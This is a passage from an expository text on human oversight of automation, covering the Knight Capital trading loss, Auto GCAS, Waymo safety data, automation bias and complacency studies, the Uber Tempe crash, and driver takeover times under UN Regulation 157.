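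Knight's router, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the function that this old code relied on to detect when an order was complete, and they did not retest the code. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old code's activation signal, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers.

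On 1 August the signal reached the eighth server and activated the old code, which kept sending orders because it received no notice that they were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders became more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost more than $460 million. Other investors also lost or made money because Knight's trading moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

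People could have intervened at several points:

- **Before installation took effect.** A second technician could have noticed the missing server, but Knight had no written procedure requiring a second check. It had introduced the code over several days, which ought to limit the damage from a faulty update, but the fault stayed hidden until the first live orders carried the signal.
- **Before the market opened.** From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails reporting an error in the old code. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. They had almost an hour and a half before trading began at 9:30.
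- **During the trading.** Senior staff saw positions building up in an account that had a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, gave no automatic warning and lagged when volumes were high. Knight had no procedure telling engineers when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The engineers then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse by activating the old code on those servers too.

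So Knight had humans on the loop, but they lacked the information to diagnose the fault and the instructions to shut the router down. Faster staff could not have enforced the account's $2 million limit either, because Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average and would have passed the limit before anyone could read the figure. An automatic control that blocks further orders once a firm reaches a preset threshold is also a form of human control, and the SEC faulted Knight for not having one.

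Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its others could also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

### When removing people makes a system safer

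Critics of human oversight could cite both cases as evidence against it. At Knight, a technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, a mistake that an automatic installation program would have avoided. Staff ignored 97 warnings, and engineers spread the fault while trying to help. In Robodebt, officials disregarded their own lawyers, and the software then followed the officials' instructions. Any task left to a person can go wrong because that person is tired, careless, prejudiced or under pressure from a minister. If a machine already does the task better, a person who can overrule it may mostly replace right answers with wrong ones. The Commission itself accepted, in a passage quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, that automation can make government decisions more consistent and accurate "when done well".

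Fighter aircraft provide the clearest example. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on something else or unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force figures that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity without first asking the pilot.

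Requiring the pilot's approval would defeat the purpose of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), because the pilot may be unconscious. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, by Kenji Thuloweit, describes a trainee who lost consciousness under g-force in an F-16 and survived because the system recovered the aircraft. He would have died if it had waited for his approval. The Air Force Research Laboratory credited Auto GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots between its introduction in 2014 and July 2020, the date of the latest confirmed case in its count. Michael Weber of the same laboratory, in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), expected the system to eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s.

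These figures come from the organisations that built and bought the system. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious. Testing also supports the claim, as Air Combat Command says the development programme covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure before the Air Force put the system into service.

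Auto GCAS takes over for a few seconds, but driverless taxis replace the driver for the whole trip. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's taxis with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They used the crashes that Waymo, a sister company of Google, had reported to the US road-safety regulator up to January 2025, and matched the human rates for location, road type and vehicle type. The taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types.

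Waymo's own researchers carried out the study, and the company supplied the mileage. The crash rates for human drivers depend partly on an estimate of unreported crashes. The study also covers too few miles for a useful comparison of deaths, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles per road death. But the error in the human benchmark would have to be enormous to explain such a large difference in injuries. The evidence is strong that removing the driver reduced injuries in the places and conditions where Waymo operated.

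However, the study compared a machine driving with a person driving. A safety engineer also needs to know how the machine alone compares with the machine under supervision, which the study did not test. Waymo still employs people who can advise a car by radio link when it meets a confusing scene. A supervisor might add little, given the evidence that people who monitor reliable machines miss errors. A good average also does not rule out a rare fault that affects every car at once. Knight's router, for example, had handled roughly 1% of American share trading before the morning it failed.

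### The conditions that make removal a hazard

**Novelty.** Auto GCAS only has to determine whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and its designers could test it over many kinds of terrain. Removing the human is riskier when the system may meet cases that nobody tested. A person helps only if they have the means to recognise such a case. Removing the human can also be dangerous in familiar cases, as in Robodebt, where officials knew all along that people on benefits have irregular earnings.

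Human approval is a good safeguard for actions that cannot be undone, provided that delay is safe and there is time to think. But waiting can also do irreversible harm, as it would have for the unconscious pilot. In such cases it is better to test the machine thoroughly beforehand.

Automated systems can repeat the same error across many cases. A thousand taxis running the same software can share a mistake, and so can 20,000 debt letters a week. If people no longer see the individual cases, the organisation needs another way to detect these shared errors. A trading firm could compare the orders leaving its system with those that entered it, which Knight Capital did not do. A government agency could have officials recalculate a random sample of debts by hand and stop the scheme if the results differ.

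Removing the human is hazardous when the system has no tested fallback. When Robodebt's software received no reply, it raised a debt by default, so the cases with the least information got the harshest result. A safe fallback would have taken no money until someone had obtained the person's payslips. Knight's engineers had no fallback and improvised one on a live market.

These conditions reinforce one another, and changing them often costs an organisation less than hiring reviewers. The bank could probably do without its clerk for small domestic payments that it holds for ten minutes before sending, if it caps the daily total and has practised stopping the software. Doing the same for large, instant foreign transfers would be reckless, because the software has never learned to assess them and nobody can recall them. A reviewer's value in those cases depends on how often the reviewer is right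 when the software is wrong.

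## Why do people over-rely on systems they are supposed to check?

Automation can make reviewers less likely to be right when the software is wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic account of how this happens. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the people running industrial plants, observed that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the operator's job. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, many of them rare and difficult.

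These tasks need skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. Because physical skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner after taking over. The expert may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. Operators also tend to take over after something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

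Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have that time.

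Even just watching a machine and calling for help is hard. Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't keep them alert, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Judging the machine's decisions is harder still. A bank may buy fraud software because its clerks miss too many thieves. If it then asks the same clerks to catch the software's mistakes, it is relying on the judgement it bought the software to replace.

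Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training. She argued from examples rather than experiments. Later experiments have supported much of her argument, but they also show that people miss a machine's mistakes for different reasons.

### Four ways to miss the same mistake

Suppose a thief uses a stolen phone to send a customer's savings abroad, and the bank's software gives the transfer a low fraud score. The clerk who should stop it could fail in four ways:

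- Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The clerk reads that the customer reported her phone stolen that morning, but releases the payment because the score is low.
- Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. The clerk never opens the customer's record.
- With a loss of situation awareness, the clerk reads the record but has followed the day's cases so loosely that the stolen phone doesn't stand out as part of a wave of thefts.
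- With a loss of skill, the clerk suspects fraud but hasn't investigated a case for years and can't remember what to ask the customer.

Lost awareness and lost skill together produce the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which an operator who has been monitoring a system resumes the task slowly or badly. Bias and complacency are hard to tell apart from outside, because the bank's log records only that the clerk released the payment. The remedy depends on the cause, since a refresher course in fraud investigation could help a clerk who has forgotten what to ask but would do little for one who never opens the record.

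### Following the aid against the evidence

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. They had 80 students use a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told these students that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

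Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Skitka and her colleagues in which students with a computer aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report. Students without the aid missed only 3% of the same events. The researchers call these misses errors of omission. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following its wrong instructions 65% of the time even though their instruments contradicted it. Skitka's report to NASA adds that 23% of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions and only one student followed none.

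On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them. The closest link was with responsibility, as students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of commission (a correlation of 0.66). However, they answered these questions after the task, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

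Skitka's explanation draws partly on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In an earlier experiment that her report cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. An automated aid may have the same effect as the other members of a group. If so, adding a second person might not help much. Skitka's team found that pairs of students were no better than single students at noticing events the aid had missed.

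Students with the aid did better overall, though people quote this result less often. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. With the aid, students gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly, and about six fewer on the other twelve. Whether the aid is worth using depends on what those twelve events are, because on a flight, eleven prompt radio calls would not make up for six ignored engine fires.

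Professional pilots make similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the cockpit's alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right procedure but did not follow it, so teaching it again would probably have achieved little.

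### Why a more reliable machine can have a worse monitor

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Forty people flew a computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. They had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes.

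After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey puts the detection rates at roughly 33% for the first group and 82% for the second. But when participants had nothing to do except watch for malfunctions, they detected them very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This suggests that participants with other tasks could still monitor the routine, but turned their attention to the steering and the fuel because those tasks plainly needed it.

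The single-task result also qualifies, but doesn't refute, Bainbridge's claim that people can't monitor for rare events. The sessions lasted only half an hour, about the limit she gave, and the routine failed far more often than a well-run power station does.

Strictly, the experiment shows that consistent machines make people complacent, though it is often taken to show that reliable ones do. The routine with constantly low reliability counted as consistent too. Highly reliable machines are nearly always consistent, and they also make errors rare, so the person checking gets little practice in recognising them and little sign that looking for them is worthwhile. Suppose the bank's clerk spends three minutes on each payment and so checks 20 an hour. If the software wrongly releases one payment in 1,000, the clerk meets a bad one about every 50 hours. If the supplier improves the rate to one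 in 10,000, the wait becomes 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work.

A worse monitor does not necessarily mean a more dangerous system. The share of errors that get through both the software and the clerk is

errors that get through = software's error rate × clerk's miss rate

Suppose the software wrongly releases 100 payments out of 100,000 and the clerk misses 20% of them, so 20 get through. An update cuts the software's errors to 50, but the clerk relaxes and now misses half, so 25 get through and customers are worse off. If the update had cut the errors to 10, even a clerk who missed 80% would let only 8 through. Better software makes the bank less safe only when the clerk's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the software's error rate falls. The greater danger may be that the bank's managers keep planning as if the clerk will catch 80% of the errors.

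Experimenters cannot easily fix over-reliance by making the machine fail more often. Bainbridge considered adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because they would stop trusting the system.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its report in 2019.

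The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each new classification discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, because false alarms could make the car brake hard. Whenever its own software was driving, Uber also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking and relied on the operator to handle emergencies like this one.

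The operator had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, its ineffective oversight of operators and its poor assessment of risks. Uber had put two people in each test car until late 2017, when it cut the number to one. It could review recordings of its operators at work but rarely did.

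Watching television at the wheel is much worse than ordinary inattention, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had given her a job that people predictably do badly. She sat alone at night in a car that usually drove itself without trouble, on a route it had driven before. Monitoring was her only assigned task, and participants in Parasuraman's experiment monitored well when they had no other task. But they did it for half an hour in a laboratory, with frequent failures to detect. The operator in Tempe had little to detect, and she took up a second task by watching television.

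The case also shows why the bank's plans should not depend on an ideal clerk. Each of Uber's decisions about braking was easier to defend if the operator was watching the road, and the company had little evidence that she was.

### Losing track of the situation

People who do look at the machine may still not understand what it is doing. In an experiment Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995, participants made navigation decisions for a car trip with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. There were five levels of help, from none to full automation. When the system failed and participants had to decide by themselves, those who had been working with full automation took longer than those who had worked manually.

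Endsley and Kiris also found that people under full automation noticed the relevant facts about as well as everyone else, but understood less well what those facts meant. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people kept some control over the decision. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. The task was simple and the measured effect was a slower decision rather than a crash, but the result suggests that showing operators more data would not solve the problem.

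Automation can also hide important data from the people checking it. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller may "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees a trend until the system is beyond control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Two years later, an engine lost power on a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific. The autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust by lowering the left wing, which hid the growing problem from the crew. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell into a steep dive. The crew regained control, but the aircraft was severely damaged.

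### Losing the skill

A loss of skill is harder to demonstrate, because researchers have to observe the same people doing the task without the machine both before and after they get used to having it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the colon with a camera. After the software was introduced, a trial randomly assigned each examination to be done with or without it, so the researchers could compare examinations done without the software before and after it arrived.

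The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies* reports that the study covered 1,443 examinations without AI by 19 experienced doctors. In these examinations, the detection rate fell from 28.4% before the software was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true effect could be small. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

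A bigger concern than chance is that the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. The trial randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without the software, but it did not randomize which doctors worked in clinics that used it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors may find fewer growths whether or not they have ever used AI. The study had no comparison group of clinics that had become equally busy without adopting the software, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

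Even if the software caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The later period covered only about three months, which seems a short time for experienced specialists to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marker and searched less carefully when it wasn't there. That would be closer to complacency, and might fade sooner than a real loss of skill. The researchers said in The Hospitalist that the fall was larger in clinics that had started with higher detection rates, which surprised them because they had expected experience to protect against it. But clinics with unusually high rates in one period tend to have lower rates in the next by chance, so this pattern is weak evidence.

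Okumura and colleagues reported more reassuring results from a prospective observational study. The Polish study is a good reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence for how much skill they will lose. Bainbridge's worry about later generations also remains untested, because all 19 doctors in the Polish study had learned to find adenomas before the software was introduced, and their successors may learn with it from the start.

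### Professionals and wrong advice

Experienced specialists also follow wrong advice when they have all the evidence they need in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly, so they still got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

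Language models give advice in fluent prose, with reasons attached. Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues tested how such advice affects doctors in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT, which the researchers had altered for one group to include errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group whose advice had no deliberate errors, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the loss was about 28 points per case.

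Both experiments compare good advice with bad, and neither comparison includes people who got no advice, so some of the gap may come from losing correct help rather than from being misled. Written cases also leave out the patient, who might contradict the diagnosis. The researchers made the advice wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, although this could just as easily have made the doctors more careful. Even so, the trial makes it hard to believe that a general course on AI is enough to prevent over-reliance.

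Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in an imagined military setting, then showed them a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and let them change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, and automation bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

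This pattern suggests that giving an organisation's reviewers a short introduction to AI could move them from mild distrust to the most credulous part of the curve. But the experiment can't show that teaching someone about AI would change how much they rely on it, because Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied the advice, not how much people knew. Participants with a strong background in AI probably also differ from the others in education and occupation. The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for a wrong answer. A military analyst might be more careful, or might be under more pressure to agree.

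### Relying too little, and relying sensibly

People also ignore machines that are right. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that participants who had seen a statistical model make forecasting mistakes were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was present. She also described an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made every decision and had to check the computer as well.

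False alarms are a common reason people ignore a machine. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's software flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 8% of the flagged payments are fraudulent. A clerk who investigates them finds about eleven honest payments for every fraudulent one and may start dismissing the warnings. The same clerk can trust the software too little when it flags a payment and too much when it doesn't, so neither "over-trusting" nor "under-trusting" fully describes the clerk's behavior.

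The arithmetic also explains why some errors only look like laziness. Among the payments that the software doesn't flag, about one in 10,000 is fraudulent. The absence of a flag is therefore evidence that a payment is honest, and a sensible clerk should be less suspicious of unflagged payments. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" partly for this reason. They argue that it suggests a mistaken explanation of why people miss the same things as an alerting system, and so leads organisations to prefer training and new procedures, which don't address all the causes.

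Checking also costs time. At £20 an hour, a clerk's three-minute check costs £1. If one payment in 1,000 is bad and the average loss is £500, the expected loss on a payment is

0.001 × £500 = £0.50

Checking every payment would therefore cost twice as much as it could save, even if the clerk never made a mistake. For payments with an average loss of £5,000, the expected loss is £5, and the check is worth making. A clerk who glances at small payments and studies large ones relies heavily but sensibly on the software. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody should call an operator complacent just for missing a fault, because even an operator who checks each display as often as is best will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator checked less often than that.

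This is a serious objection to much of the evidence on complacency. In Parasuraman's experiment, people who neglected a steady routine may have been dividing their attention reasonably between three tasks. The objection is weaker for errors of commission, at least when the contrary evidence is on the same screen. Skitka's students could have checked a gauge at a glance, and they knew the gauges were always right.

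The bank's calculation counts the clerk's wages and the money lost, but it ignores that the bank saves the wages while the customer who loses her savings bears the harm. It also assumes that the error rate stays at one in 1,000. After a faulty update, the rate might be one in ten, and clerks who had sensibly stopped checking small payments would have no way to tell that it had changed. Relying on the software is therefore sensible only if somebody keeps measuring how often it is wrong.

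## How long does a person need to take back control?

A driver who has stopped watching the road needs time to start again, even if it was sensible to stop. Suppose a woman is reading a newspaper while her car drives itself along a motorway at 130 km/h. Roadworks close her lane ahead, the car can't find a way through, and a chime tells her to take over. To do so safely, she has to:

1. notice the chime and realise that it is meant for her;
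2. look up at the road;
3. understand what is there, such as the closed lane and the lorry beside her;
4. decide whether to brake or move over;
5. turn the wheel or press a pedal;
6. steady the car at a suitable speed in its new position.

Some of these steps overlap. She can reach for the wheel while still working out where the lorry is, because the movement is practised and requires no knowledge of the traffic. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some count it as complete at the first physical sign of readiness, such as hands on the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

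The choice of measure matters because the time to get physically ready and the time to a deliberate input depend on different things. Two of the reviewed studies found that the time to get physically ready hardly changed between situations, which suggests something close to a reflex. The time to a deliberate input depends more on what the driver has to understand. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Even a deliberate input is an imperfect sign of understanding, since a startled driver may swerve before seeing the hazard.

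### What the experiments measured

Most experiments have tested emergencies. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examined unhurried takeovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and took over when the car prompted them. Takeover times were longer and varied more when drivers were reading. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), the drivers were aged 20 to 52, the simulated speed was 70 mph, and the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At that speed, the car would travel about 800 metres during the slowest takeover.

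These drivers had no deadline, so the slowest may not have been hurrying. But a designer who expected every driver to respond within a few seconds would have been wrong about some of them, even in a group of only 26 people, none over 52.

The largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out what affected takeover time, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

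| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
| A long time allowance, compared with a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |

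People take longer to take over when they have more time because they use some of it. Takeover time is therefore partly a choice, and the longer times don't mean that extra time makes people worse at driving. The slowest group in the synthesis had a 60-second countdown. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, shows the same pattern. Drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to take over when researchers allowed them three seconds, and 3.04 seconds when researchers allowed them seven.

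A short takeover time in an emergency experiment therefore shows how fast people can act under pressure, not that they act well. Several studies have found that drivers with less time react faster but steer and brake less smoothly. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), written by two members of the team behind the synthesis, stresses that the synthesis measured the time of the takeover and not its quality.

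The results are also optimistic because participants got to practise. They were about a second faster on their second attempt, and *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* found a similar improvement with experience on real roads. In that study, twenty people travelled through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area in a car that only appeared to drive itself. Owners of a very reliable car would rarely get this practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

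Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite four manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers, in which the average time for each company ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These short times come from test drivers whose job was to watch for trouble, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter reading a newspaper would take control.

### The slowest drivers

Most people respond within a few seconds, but a minority take much longer. Takeover times are therefore skewed, since the average is already too short for any driver to be much faster. Martens and Zhang point out that collisions come from the outliers. Eriksson and Stanton complained that designers had moved from accommodating everyone to designing for the mean or median driver.

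The size of the minority matters more than the average does. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.84 seconds. Suppose their individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve that often fits reaction times. Its two parameters are

σ² = ln(1 + (1.84 / 4.33)²) ≈ 0.166

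μ = ln(4.33) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.38

and the time that 99% of these drivers would meet is

e^(μ + 2.33σ) ≈ 10.3 seconds

One takeover in 100 would take more than ten seconds, although the average is under four and a half. If a country's cars made 100,000 takeover requests a day, about 1,000 drivers would need more than ten seconds to take back control. The exact figure depends on the assumed distribution of takeover times, which experiments with a few dozen participants can't confirm so far from the average.

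Adding a fixed margin to every average doesn't solve this either. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.82) between the average takeover time in an experimental condition and the spread around it. Whatever slows the typical driver, such as holding a phone, also tends to widen the gap between typical drivers and the slowest ones.

### Who is the fallback?

How much these seconds matter depends on what the car does until the driver takes over. SAE International, an engineering standards body, addresses this in J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels.

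| Level | Who drives | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking | The driver |
| 1 | The driver, with continuous help on either steering or speed | The driver |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises | The driver |
| 3 | The system, in specified conditions | A person who takes over on request |
| 4 | The system, in specified conditions | The system |
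| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

At Level 2, the driver is on the loop and must intervene without being prompted. At Level 3, the driver may do something else, and so may not be watching the road when the car issues a takeover request. The driver must still respond to that request and to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre. Level 3 therefore depends on the system detecting when it can't drive safely, and a car that mistakes a parked lorry for open road won't issue a request.

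The levels describe how a manufacturer has divided the driving between the person and the car, not how safe the car is. A badly designed Level 4 car could be more dangerous than a well-designed Level 2 one.

### The ten-second rule

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) turns the Level 3 arrangement into requirements that a regulator can test. It covers automated lane keeping systems on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing directions. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the current one allows 130 km/h. (Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) contains separate rules for systems that assist a driver who remains in control.)

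Under Regulation No. 157, when a car needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. It must make the demand more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and stops. It may not begin this manoeuvre until ten seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has failed severely. Outside such failures, it should avoid braking harder than 4 metres per second squared for more than a moment.

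At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres a second, so it travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres:

36.1 × 10 + 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 520 metres

For an event the car can predict, such as reaching the end of the permitted road, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point. That means more than half a kilometre ahead at a steady 130 km/h, compared with about 200 metres at the original, lower limit of 60 km/h.

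Car sensors usually can't detect things reliably from half a kilometre away, so the regulation has a separate rule for unplanned events such as roadworks. The car issues the takeover demand as soon as it detects the event, and it remains responsible for avoiding a collision during the ten seconds the driver has to take over. If it can avoid a collision only by braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, it must carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself.

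The regulation also distinguishes between holding the wheel and paying attention. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel doesn't switch the system off unless the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from their gaze. A driver can still override the system by steering deliberately, or by using the pedals while holding the wheel. The car must turn off any film on its built-in screen when it issues the demand, but it can't remove other distractions, such as a newspaper. A camera can establish only that someone is looking at the road, and Endsley and Kiris found that people working with full automation could notice the relevant facts without grasping what they meant.

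Before any transition demand, the car checks that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. The car might take 30 seconds to notice that a driver has fallen asleep. It could then sound a warning for 15 seconds and wait ten more after the demand, so almost a minute could pass before it began to stop. That delay would be reckless in a Level 2 car and is tolerable here only because the system has to drive safely the whole time.

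### Driving without a fallback driver

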